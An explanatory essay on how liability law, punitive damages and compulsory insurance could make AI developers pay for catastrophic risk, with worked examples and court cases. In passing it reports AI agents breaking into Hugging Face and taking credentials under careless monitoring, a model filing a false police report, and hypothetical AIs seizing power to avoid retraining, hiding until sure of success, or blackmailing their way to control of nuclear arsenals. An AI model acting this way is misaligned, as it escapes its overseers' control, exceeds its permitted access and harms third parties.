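*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*H* is the victims' harm. Legislators would choose *M*, a minimum amount, and *F*, a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is how many of Hanson's eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI was an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, was improving itself, had greatly changed its values, deceived people on purpose, stole from outsiders, fought its owners for control of itself, and was carelessly monitored by its owners.

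For the same $50 million accident, if *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, the damages are $240 million with two warning signs and about $15 billion with all eight. If *F* is 3, they reach about $394 billion with all eight. Legislators would therefore have to estimate the danger when they chose *F*, even though juries would only have to count the warning signs.

Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that Hanson's formula would limit it less than it seems to. Many of the warning signs are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a partly self-improving system counts. The formula also gives every sign the same weight. Weil's own formula is based directly on the risk the developer took, but its inputs are much harder to estimate. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested as a compromise that experts work out a simple rule that approximates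 Weil's formula, and Weil agreed that a legislature could require juries to follow one.

### Legal obstacles

Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, so Weil's scheme would need courts or legislatures to drop that condition. He doubts courts will, since they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory. He also admits that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes politicians will one day fear AI enough to consider banning further development, and that making companies pay for their risks will then look moderate.

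A state could remove the malice requirement by statute, but not the constitutional limits on the size of punitive awards. *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had risked a customer's money by refusing to settle claims over a fatal crash. Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. It said that few awards with more than a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit might be one to one where the compensation is substantial.

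The Utah Supreme Court had argued that State Farm would be punished in at most one out of every 50,000 cases. A low chance of punishment is the usual reason for multiplying damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that this argument had little to do with the harm to the customer.

A punitive award of nine times the compensatory damages would be $450 million for the $50 million accident, instead of $100 billion. With a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $5 million in total damages. Even with a 1 in 10 chance, it would expect to pay $50 million, far less than the $200 million it would cost to remove the fault.

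A later case, *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), is worse for Weil. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury can't punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It can consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the award Weil proposes would be for potential harm to strangers. The plaintiff could argue that the catastrophe would have killed him too, but at $10 million per life, a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying is worth only $1,000.

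Weil replies that a statute announcing the awards in advance would give companies fair notice, one of the Court's main concerns. A fixed formula would also make awards less arbitrary. The Court left some room in both cases. It may allow a higher ratio when an especially bad act causes only a small financial loss, and a jury can consider danger to the public when judging how bad the conduct was. But $50 million isn't a small loss, and a statute wouldn't make plaintiffs of people outside the lawsuit. Unless the Supreme Court changes its mind, Weil's awards seem unlikely to survive at close to the size he needs.

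### Asking a jury about extinction

If the awards were legal, a jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil would have experts test the model and identify specific ways it could cause a disaster. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and the chance that a capable model would do it. If both are 1 percent and the disaster would cost $10 trillion, that scenario adds $1 billion to the uninsurable risk. The total is a minimum, because the experts may have missed some scenarios.

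Experts disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. In the example, if one side's expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and the other's puts it at 1 in 100,000, the jury has to choose between awards of $1 trillion and $10 billion. Weil isn't too worried about this. He says juries already put numbers on pain and suffering, and a developer deciding how careful to be will respond to the average award it expects, so individual juries can be wildly wrong as long as they aren't biased.

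Even if jury awards are right on average, unpredictable ones weaken the incentive for a developer that can't afford to pay the largest. Suppose half of all juries would award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. The average award is still $100 billion, but a developer worth $40 billion would pay $10 billion in half of cases and $40 billion in the rest, or $25 billion on average. If every jury awarded exactly $100 billion, it would pay $40 billion each time.

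Another problem is that wrongful death suits in almost every state compensate survivors for what they have lost, not the dead person for the loss of his life. Taken literally, this means a quick and painless extinction would do no compensable harm, because it would leave no survivors. Weil doesn't expect a court to rule that way, but he would change the statutes to be safe.

The jury would also have to ignore hindsight, since Weil wants the estimate to reflect what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A near miss can suggest which routes to examine, but under his written proposal it can't raise the estimated risk. If experts can estimate the risk without using the accident, they could in principle do so when the developer releases the model. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging for the risk earlier, through a government fee on each training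 run. In the example, a $1 billion fee would give the developer the same incentive as a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion award, but the developer could pay the fee.

Weil thinks that nobody can yet assess a system's danger well enough to tax it in advance, and that how the system fails will provide some evidence of what its developer should have known. That evidence may help a jury judge the developer's conduct, but it's less clear how it would help the jury estimate the probability of extinction.

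The scheme would also make the candor problem worse, since an internal memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could support a $100 billion award. Weil's standard partly addresses this by including risks the developer should have known about, so a developer couldn't escape liability by not investigating. But a plaintiff would still find it easier to quote a memo than to prove what an investigation would have found.

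### When the award bankrupts the company

Weil wants to avoid the problem of companies that can't pay for catastrophes, but a $100 billion award brings it back. A developer can't lose more than it has, so when near misses are rare, its expected payment falls well short of the $1 billion risk it created:

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Expected payment by a developer worth $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
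| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $40 million |

An award that bankrupts the developer can still deter it. The developer would spend $200 million to remove the fault if the chance of a near miss were 1 in 100, but not if it were 1 in 1,000.

The owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can make a company more or less careful, depending on what is most likely to bankrupt it. A profitable company mainly at risk from a huge damages award may take even more care than a company that could pay in full. But a company that is likely to run out of money anyway will cut safety spending, because that spending brings bankruptcy closer. So Weil's awards might make a rich lab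 very cautious and have little effect on a startup with six months of cash.

The model assumes that safety spending only adds to costs, as pollution controls usually do. Customers may pay more for a safer AI product, which would give even a struggling startup some reason to make it safe.

### Fixing the small accident instead

A developer could also respond by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this danger, and his formula guards against it. If near misses become rarer but the risk of catastrophe doesn't fall, the award for each near miss rises by the same factor, so the expected payment stays the same.

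Suppose a $50 million monitoring tool would prevent nine out of ten near misses but do nothing about the catastrophe. The chance of a near miss would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the award would rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A developer that could pay any award would still expect to pay $1 billion, so it would remove the fault instead of buying the tool.

The developer worth $40 billion would buy the tool. Its $50 million price, $40 million in expected damages and a $4 million expected loss from the catastrophe itself add up to $94 million, less than half the cost of removing the fault. Weil's scheme would then have prevented most of the warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

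The elasticity term divides the total among different kinds of accident, so it helps when a developer can choose which of several dangerous behaviors to fix. It doesn't help here, because when a model has only one kind of near miss, *EP* equals *EA* and the term cancels out.

A developer could also hide a near miss by paying the plaintiff to keep quiet. A plaintiff with a claim to $100 billion would demand billions, so the developer would still have a reason to be careful. But if part of any award goes to a safety fund, both sides can gain by settling privately and leaving the fund with nothing. To prevent that, the law would have to give the fund a share of settlements too, or let it object to them.

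Trout worries that developers facing such uncertain punitive awards may think it less risky to invest in a strong legal team than in safety.

### Catastrophes without a warning

The scheme can't work for a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents. Weil concedes this in *The limits of liability* (2024). Filan pressed him on the worst case, an AI system that either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Such a system might never cause a near miss, because it would wait until it was sure to succeed.

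Weil answered that many dangerous systems wouldn't wait. An AI whose only goal is to finish its clinical trial may have no reason to avoid getting caught afterward. Another might try to seize power too early because it expects its developer to retrain it. He also pointed out that the scheme can work even if no near miss happens, because a developer that thinks one is likely already has a reason to make the model safer.

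So punitive damages can deter a developer that doesn't believe AI could cause extinction, as long as it expects that a near miss could happen and that a jury would make it pay. *Foom Liability*, a LessWrong reply to Hanson's piece of the same name, is mainly concerned with labs that are overconfident about safety but would still respond to the threat of penalties for medium-sized accidents. Its guess is that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. It gives liability insurance for such accidents a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which it still considers a lot given the danger.

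Some of the most alarming near misses might not injure anyone. The reply describes an AI that uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before someone shuts it down, with no clear harm to innocent people. It suggests a penalty of $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Weil's formula would yield no punitive damages here, because it multiplies the uninsurable risk by the plaintiff's share of the compensable harm, which is zero. Hanson's minimum would help if the victims' losses were tiny, but he also requires that the AI hurt somebody.

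### Were there near misses in 2026?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to how much people use AI, while the worst losses are getting larger. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2026 the cases included wrongful deaths and claims that AI systems had practiced law without a license. If this trend continued, it would be awkward for Weil's proposal, because the necessary award would quadruple if near misses became half as likely for a given model and the potential catastrophe doubled in size.

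The suicide cases are terrible, but most are poor examples of near misses for a catastrophe. A helpline pop-up or an age check might have saved a teenager's life, but neither would stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The elasticity is therefore close to zero, and Weil's formula would add little to the damages. It might add more if a family could show that a chatbot had deliberately manipulated its user, since the ability to manipulate people could be dangerous on a larger scale.

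The false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police looks more like the kind of behavior Weil worries about, but it's hard to see who suffered a loss worth suing over.

The attack on Hugging Face fits much better. Better isolation and monitoring would have prevented the break-in and would also make it harder for a more capable system to escape permanently. OpenAI's systems showed four of the warning signs on Hanson's checklist: they were agents, could do a wide range of tasks, took credentials that weren't theirs and apparently had careless monitors. A jury might add a fifth, for fighting their owners' control.

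Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, the uninsurable risk was valued at $1 billion, and OpenAI should have foreseen a 1 in 4 chance of such a break-in. Under Weil's formula, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face $4 billion in punitive damages, which it could probably raise. OpenAI's experts would dispute the $1 billion, perhaps by arguing that the behavior of agents with reduced safety training in an internal test is weak evidence about the models OpenAI releases. A nine-to-one limit would cap the punitive award at $45 million, less than half the value of the computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI to donate.

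Hugging Face might have sued if its claim had been worth $4 billion, and its lawyers could then have demanded the agents' records instead of asking for them in public.

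## Securing payment: compulsory insurance and state backing

The law could require AI developers to carry insurance, as nearly every American state requires of drivers, so that victims could collect even if a developer went bankrupt. Because the insurer pays for accidents, it also has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for being careless. Compulsory insurance might therefore restore some of the deterrence lost when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes.

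### What an insurer adds

In the earlier example, a company with $1 billion could cause $10 billion in harm. It should spend $31 million on care, but it spends only $9 million because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the law makes it buy $10 billion of cover from an insurer that charges exactly the expected loss.

| Insurance | Company's spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
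|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | 1% | $100 million |
| Premium depends on the company's precautions | $31 million | 0.3% | $31 million |
| Same premium whatever the company does | Nothing | 10% | $1 billion |

If the insurer can see the company's precautions and base premiums on them, each worthwhile precaution saves the company more in premiums than it costs. If the insurer can't see them, the company gains nothing by being careful, a problem known as moral hazard, and insurance makes the public ten times worse off than no insurance would. An insurer that expected this would have to charge $1 billion, everything the company has, and would probably refuse to sell the policy.

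*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the tools insurers use against moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, make cover conditional on safety practices, refuse to pay a claim if the company broke the terms, and make the company bear part of each loss. In the example, making the company pay the first $1 billion would bring its spending on care back to $9 million even at a flat premium. Inspections and conditions would have to bring about the rest of the spending.

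Where the law forbids a company to operate without insurance, an insurer's refusal works like the denial of a license, which gives a private business a lot of power. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) concedes that insurers aren't democratically accountable and don't have to consider the public interest, only their own losses.

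None of this works without liability, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If victims of the $10 billion accident had a 20 percent chance of winning, the insurer would expect to pay a fifth as much, and even a perfectly priced premium would lead the company to spend only $13 million on care. When victims can't legally recover a loss, such as the sales that shops would lose in a payment outage, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect the company.

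Contracts can have a similar effect. According to Allen, OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that pays $2 million a year for a model and owes patients $50 million because of the model's mistakes could recover at most $2 million from OpenAI. The hospital's insurer, which has no way to inspect the model, would then bear most of the cost.

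### Oil drillers in Texas

The best evidence that compulsory cover changes what companies do comes from oil and gas. Drillers are supposed to plug their wells when they run dry and clean up any pollution, but a small company can pump the oil and then go bankrupt. A 2001 Texas law made drillers buy cover for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, so careless companies with little money paid the most.

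Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to study the effects. The law should have changed little for large drillers, who could already pay for the damage they did. Small drillers had been able to escape liability through bankruptcy. After the law, their environmental record improved substantially and they produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

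This is what Shavell's theory predicts when companies can no longer avoid paying. The evidence is also more useful for judging AI policy than most studies of product liability, because it comes from a rule aimed at companies that couldn't pay. But insurers had decades of experience with oil wells, and a driller's past violations predicted its future ones well. An insurer asked to cover a new AI model has much less information for judging the risk.

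The cover that states and the federal government require from drillers is also often too small to pay for the damage. Drillers usually meet the requirement with a bond, under which another company promises to pay if the driller doesn't. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* found that the companies in the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020 had bought $281 million in bonds, against environmental liabilities they themselves put at $1.6 billion. Cleaning up their 57,000 wells could cost as much as $10.3 billion, or about $180,000 a well, while the bonds came to less than $5,000 a well. Public Citizen is a campaigning group and the $10.3 billion is a high estimate, but even on the companies' own figures the bonds covered less than a fifth of their liabilities.

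The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the size of a company's bond in Texas depends on how many wells it has, and quotes a critic who expects taxpayers to pay for plugging many of them. So a bond can make small drillers more careful and still leave the public to pay most of the cost of plugging wells. Bonds work partly because each driller has to persuade someone with money at stake to back it.

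### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance against hacking shows how the same idea can fail, because insurers profited without doing much to prevent attacks. Allen summarizes a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and coverage, asked companies for few security measures, and seldom checked that they were in place. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

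*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to explain why insurers succeed as regulators in some industries and fail in others. Its author, Trout, works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. He starts by asking what makes companies careless. Insurance adds little where customers already keep companies careful. It helps most against catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product, especially since managers tend to underestimate disasters they've never seen.

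Whether insurers then reduce the risk depends on who buys the insurance, what kind of risk it covers, what kind of insurer sells it, and how the insurance market is organized. Competition can discourage insurers from reducing risk. If one insurer demands expensive tests, a developer can go to another that doesn't. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, whose customers can use the results for free.

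Trout sees several problems at AI developers that an insurer could help correct. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research costs a lot up front while also benefiting their rivals. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but each company bears only part of that cost. He also thinks founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He concludes that insurance could make frontier AI noticeably safer, but that the right kind is unlikely to appear unless the government requires it.

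He warns against a broad requirement that developers could meet with any policy. He would require a few large developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual, a single specialized insurer that they own together. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself. A captive doesn't bring in an outsider with money at stake, so it adds little money for victims and doesn't check the developer's work. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives.

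The members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, which gives them a reason to inspect each other. They also understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. But five rivals might prefer to agree on easy standards, especially if strict ones would delay all their releases. A mutual also has little money beyond what its members put in, so it can spread a loss among developers but can't pay for one that is too large for the industry to cover.

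### The nuclear model

The United States has insured a potentially catastrophic technology since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power plants. The current version works in four steps:

1. The owner of each large plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance for the site.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay nothing into this pool until there is an accident, so their contributions are called retrospective premiums.
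3. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to about $15 billion. Together with the private insurance, that makes roughly $15.5 billion, or slightly more with a surcharge for legal costs. The industry's liability stops there.
4. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. No fund exists for this, so they would depend on a vote.

Collecting the whole pool would take over six years, because an owner has to pay at most about $25 million per reactor in any year. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors as well as the plant's owner, so victims, unlike most people who sue, have little need to fight over which of them was to blame.

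The pool gives every owner a stake in how the others run their plants. If an accident costs $5.25 billion and private insurance leaves $4.75 billion unpaid, owners owe $50 million for each of the 95 reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects and grades plants. The pool may have encouraged this, although owners also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant in the country. The pool's weakness is that a careless owner contributes as much per reactor as a careful one.

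Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies aren't liable for damage above it. Its size depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage, the subsidy is worth about $1.8 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth about $18 million. A company relieved of that cost may build too many reactors, and it has no financial reason to take precautions that matter only in the largest accidents.

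The usual defense of the cap is that most owners of nuclear plants would go bankrupt long before paying $200 billion, so the cap costs victims less than it appears to, while the pool gives them money they couldn't otherwise collect. That argument is good when the company is worth less than the pool, but it would be weak for the richest AI developers. A $15.5 billion cap would free Alphabet, for example, from damages it could easily afford.

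Allen points out that reactors are also easier to insure than AI models. There are about a hundred of them, their locations are known, and one federal agency inspects them all. A faulty model might do damage through thousands of businesses at once, and a court would first have to decide whether those losses counted as one accident.

### Making the state the insurer

In his earlier paper, which proposed a fee on each training run, Trout goes further than the nuclear model and would make the government itself the insurer. Any developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing to train a model would have to take part. That amount would be adjusted for how efficiently the developer's methods use computing.

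He argues that the government already bears this risk without being paid for it. No government could credibly promise to abandon the victims of a huge disaster, and developers know that. A fee charged in advance would at least make them pay for the protection. But the fee would encourage safety only if it depended on how dangerous the model is. The government used to provide some of the insurance for nuclear power and charged a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum output, so an owner couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

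Under Trout's scheme, a government agency would estimate how much harm different disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate how likely each one is. Multiplying the two gives the fee, which was $1 billion in the earlier example.

Most of the experts would be independent, but some would work for developers, who know the most about their own models and have a reason to play down the danger. To address this, Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose 100 experts must say whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 10,000 and predict how the others will answer. They predict that 20 will say yes, but 35 do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus.

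People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, and the method relies on this tendency. An expert who believes the danger is high should therefore expect more people to say yes than the group predicts, so answering honestly gives him the best chance of a bonus. This holds only if he expects most of the others to answer honestly too.

A bonus wouldn't persuade a developer to give an answer that raised its own fee by hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout suggests making the bonuses very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option leaves each developer free to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models, but Trout counts on this to make it harder for developers to agree to lie together. He would also fine developers that collude and reward people who report them.

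The survey can at best reveal what experts really think. If they all underestimate the danger, the fee will be too low, and nobody can check their estimates against past disasters because there haven't been any. A survey does have advantages over the jury in Weil's scheme, since it can draw on many more people and the experts can change their answers every year.

A more practical problem is that Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing. If the survey covered only that, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same fee for models trained with the same amount of computing, and the scheme would repeat the mistake he finds in nuclear power. The experts would also have to judge each developer's safety measures, and they would need access to the developer to do so.

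Trout would spend the fees on safety research and let developers help choose the projects. Under the matching formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If a single developer gives $4 million, the project gets no match. The formula directs more money to research that several companies find useful, which none of them has enough reason to pay for alone.

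He insists that liability stay in place behind the scheme and fall only on the developers. Otherwise the developers could dispute whose risk they were paying for, and the fees would look arbitrary.

### The market in 2026

Private insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, according to Allen. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that state regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests from companies including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers don't always use approved exclusions. AIG, for example, asked for one, then said it had no current plans to apply it.

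Some exclusions are worded very broadly. One insurer's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it mentioned AI. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

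Many older policies don't mention AI, so nobody knows whether they cover the losses it causes until there is a claim, and insurers that haven't noticed the risk can't be working to reduce it. A July report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers estimated that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies, whose premiums don't include a charge for it.

Insurers are holding back mainly because they have little past experience to calculate from, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the core challenge, and because the losses so far vary enormously. Air Canada's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

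The other is that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim, and the insurer can be confident that the total won't be much over $130 million. If the losses would all come from a fault in one model that every business uses, there is a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but only a very large insurer could pay $10 billion in one year.

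A small specialist market is growing anyway. Armilla insures businesses for up to $25 million against AI systems that perform badly or make things up. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million and requires its customers to meet a safety standard, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. The insurer is acting as a regulator here, though so far only on a small scale. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect the market to grow as cyber insurance did and think the worries about insuring AI are overblown. They may well be right about ordinary business losses, but the cyber market took about twenty years to mature.

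AI developers have much less insurance than they could need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full cost of its copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The four nonprofits cited this warning in their November suit. Companies list every risk they can think of in S-1 filings, partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. Still, it matches what insurance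 brokers have been saying, and it comes from a company that has tried to buy the cover.

Allen's paper for CSIS makes four proposals:

- a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers have losses to calculate from
- a group of state and federal officials to narrow the exclusions and make insurers declare what they cover
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, with private insurance and an industry pool underneath it, as in nuclear power
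- government licenses for private organizations that verify the safety of AI systems

The database is the easiest to support. Allen models it on the system through which pilots report their own near misses in return for some protection from penalties. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also want better incident data and would make reporting compulsory. The database might also ease the candor problem if the law kept plaintiffs from using the reports.

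The proposal for private verifiers is weaker. Its designer, the nonprofit Fathom, paid for Allen's research. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a license and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. But verifiers would still have a financial reason to please the developers, who decide whether to hire them again.

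An Ohio bill would also presume that a verified developer isn't liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had deliberately misbehaved, misled the verifier or hidden a danger. If the verifier simply made a mistake, the victim would probably lose, and the developer's insurer would have nothing to pay. The bill would make AI cheaper to insure partly by removing the liability that gives insurers a reason to care about safety.

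### How high private insurance can reach

What insurers can usefully cover depends on the size of the loss and on whether it would strike many policyholders at once.

| Loss from one event | Who could pay |
|---|---|
| Up to about $50 million | Specialist insurers, for businesses that use AI |
| Up to a few hundred million dollars | Insurers of the largest developers, together |
| Up to tens of billions | The richest developers, or a compulsory industry pool |
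| Hundreds of billions | A government |
| Many trillions | Nobody, in full |

Private insurance fits the ordinary harms best. Wrong medical advice, for example, injures patients one at a time, and insurers can learn from each claim. According to an industry analysis that Allen reproduces, most existing product liability policies still cover injuries and property damage from faulty AI, though about 80 percent of the combinations of AI risk and policy type it examined were excluded. For these harms, the government mainly needs to make sure small developers buy insurance, as Texas did with small drillers.

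For losses between hundreds of millions and tens of billions of dollars, private insurers could cover more than they do now, but probably only if the law created the demand. An attack by runaway AI agents that shut down a few hundred companies would fall in this range. The July report suggests $500 million of private cover for each developer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Investors could add to this by buying catastrophe bonds, on which they would earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happened. The pool should supplement each developer's own liability without capping it, because a cap would leave the richest developers with less to lose than they have today.

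Only a government could cover much larger losses. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that private companies can't provide enough reinsurance (insurance for insurers) even for ordinary cyberattacks, and wants a federal program to cover the shortfall. The pathogen in the earlier example would cost $910 billion, and a $30 billion pool would cover about 3 percent of that. The federal government could borrow the rest, which is roughly an eighth of what it spends in a year.

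If a million people died, the loss would exceed what the federal government spends in a year, and the government could compensate survivors only partially or over decades. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. For harms on that scale, the fee is a tax on danger, as Trout recognizes, and it helps only if it makes developers act more safely beforehand.

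## Harms spread thinly over many people

Liability can also fail because the harm to each person is very small. Suppose a fault in an AI shopping assistant makes each of its 50 million users overpay by $20. Together they lose $1 billion, which a large developer could afford to repay. But hardly anyone will go to small claims court over $20, and no lawyer will take the case for a share of it. If one user in 10,000 sues and wins, the developer pays $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on fixing the fault, even though the fix would save its users $1 billion.

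Some diffuse harms have too many causes to trace to one company, such as losses from the scam messages that criminals wrote with several companies' models. Sometimes nobody can identify the victims. If fake medical papers written by AI made doctors slightly worse at their jobs, some patients would die as a result, but nobody could say which ones. Courts also don't compensate people for many diffuse harms, such as the internet becoming less trustworthy, employers replacing workers with software, or a few AI companies gaining too much political power.

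### Class actions

A class action can bring claims this small to court, but how much it deters depends on the settlement. Some settlements make the company pay a fixed sum, while others let it pay only the people who file a claim and keep the rest. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission reviewed consumer class actions and found that only about 4 percent of the people who received a notice filed a claim. At that rate, the shopping assistant's developer would pay $40 million of the $1 billion. Suppose it thinks a class action has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and ignore legal fees:

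| How users recover | Developer's expected payment | Makes the $50 million fix? |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 sues alone and wins | $100,000 | No |
| Class action that pays only those who file a claim | $12 million | No |
| Class action with a fixed $1 billion fund | $300 million | Yes |

Companies can often rule out class actions by contract. Many include a clause in their terms that requires customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. In 2011 the Supreme Court let AT&T enforce such a clause against customers who complained about paying about $30 in tax on a phone advertised as free. These clauses bind only people who accepted the terms, so they don't stop strangers from suing.

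The claims also have to be alike. An identical overcharge suits a class action, but depression after months of talking to a chatbot doesn't, because each user has a different history. And everyone in the class needs a concrete injury. TransUnion, a credit bureau, wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them couldn't recover damages for this in federal court, because TransUnion hadn't sent the false reports to anyone.

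The copyright case that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion shows how well a class action can work when these conditions hold. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It agreed to destroy the files and pay about $3,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 works that qualified. Few of the authors could have afforded to sue alone. Their lawyers had a list of the books, Anthropic had done the same thing to all of them, and copyright law sets a minimum award per work, so no author had to prove a loss.

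### Tobacco and opioids

A government can sue over its own losses, which may be large even when nobody can trace them to particular citizens. For about forty years, smokers who sued tobacco companies almost always lost, largely because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued for what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The state could use statistics to estimate how much smoking added to its bills, without proving what had caused any one patient's cancer.

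Nearly every other state also sued the tobacco companies. Four states settled separately for about $40 billion, and in November 1998 the other 46 settled for $206 billion over 25 years. The companies agreed to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, closed trade groups that had cast doubt on the science, and released millions of pages of internal documents. They also raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, although higher taxes and public health campaigns also contributed.

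The price rise made smokers pay for more of the harm, and they bought fewer cigarettes, which is how strict liability works in Shavell's theory. But the settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 warning. By 2003 the companies had more than doubled their marketing spending, mostly on discounts that offset part of the price rise. Their annual payments to the states also depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so the states lose money when people quit.

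The opioid suits involved many more contributing causes, since manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, doctors and illegal dealers all played a part. Thousands of cities, counties and states sued, often for public nuisance, and have obtained settlements worth more than $50 billion. In the largest, which took effect in 2022, three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $26 billion. Johnson & Johnson also agreed to stop selling opioids, and the distributors had to pool their shipment data so that a pharmacy can't hide suspicious orders by splitting them among suppliers. Pooling the data is sensible, but the requirement came ten years after opioid prescriptions peaked, when most overdose deaths involved illegal fentanyl.

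Courts also disagree about whether public nuisance law covers products. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law doesn't extend to selling a legal product. Ohio's highest court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute bars similar claims. An AI developer may therefore face a large nuisance claim in one state but not in another.

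### Social media on trial

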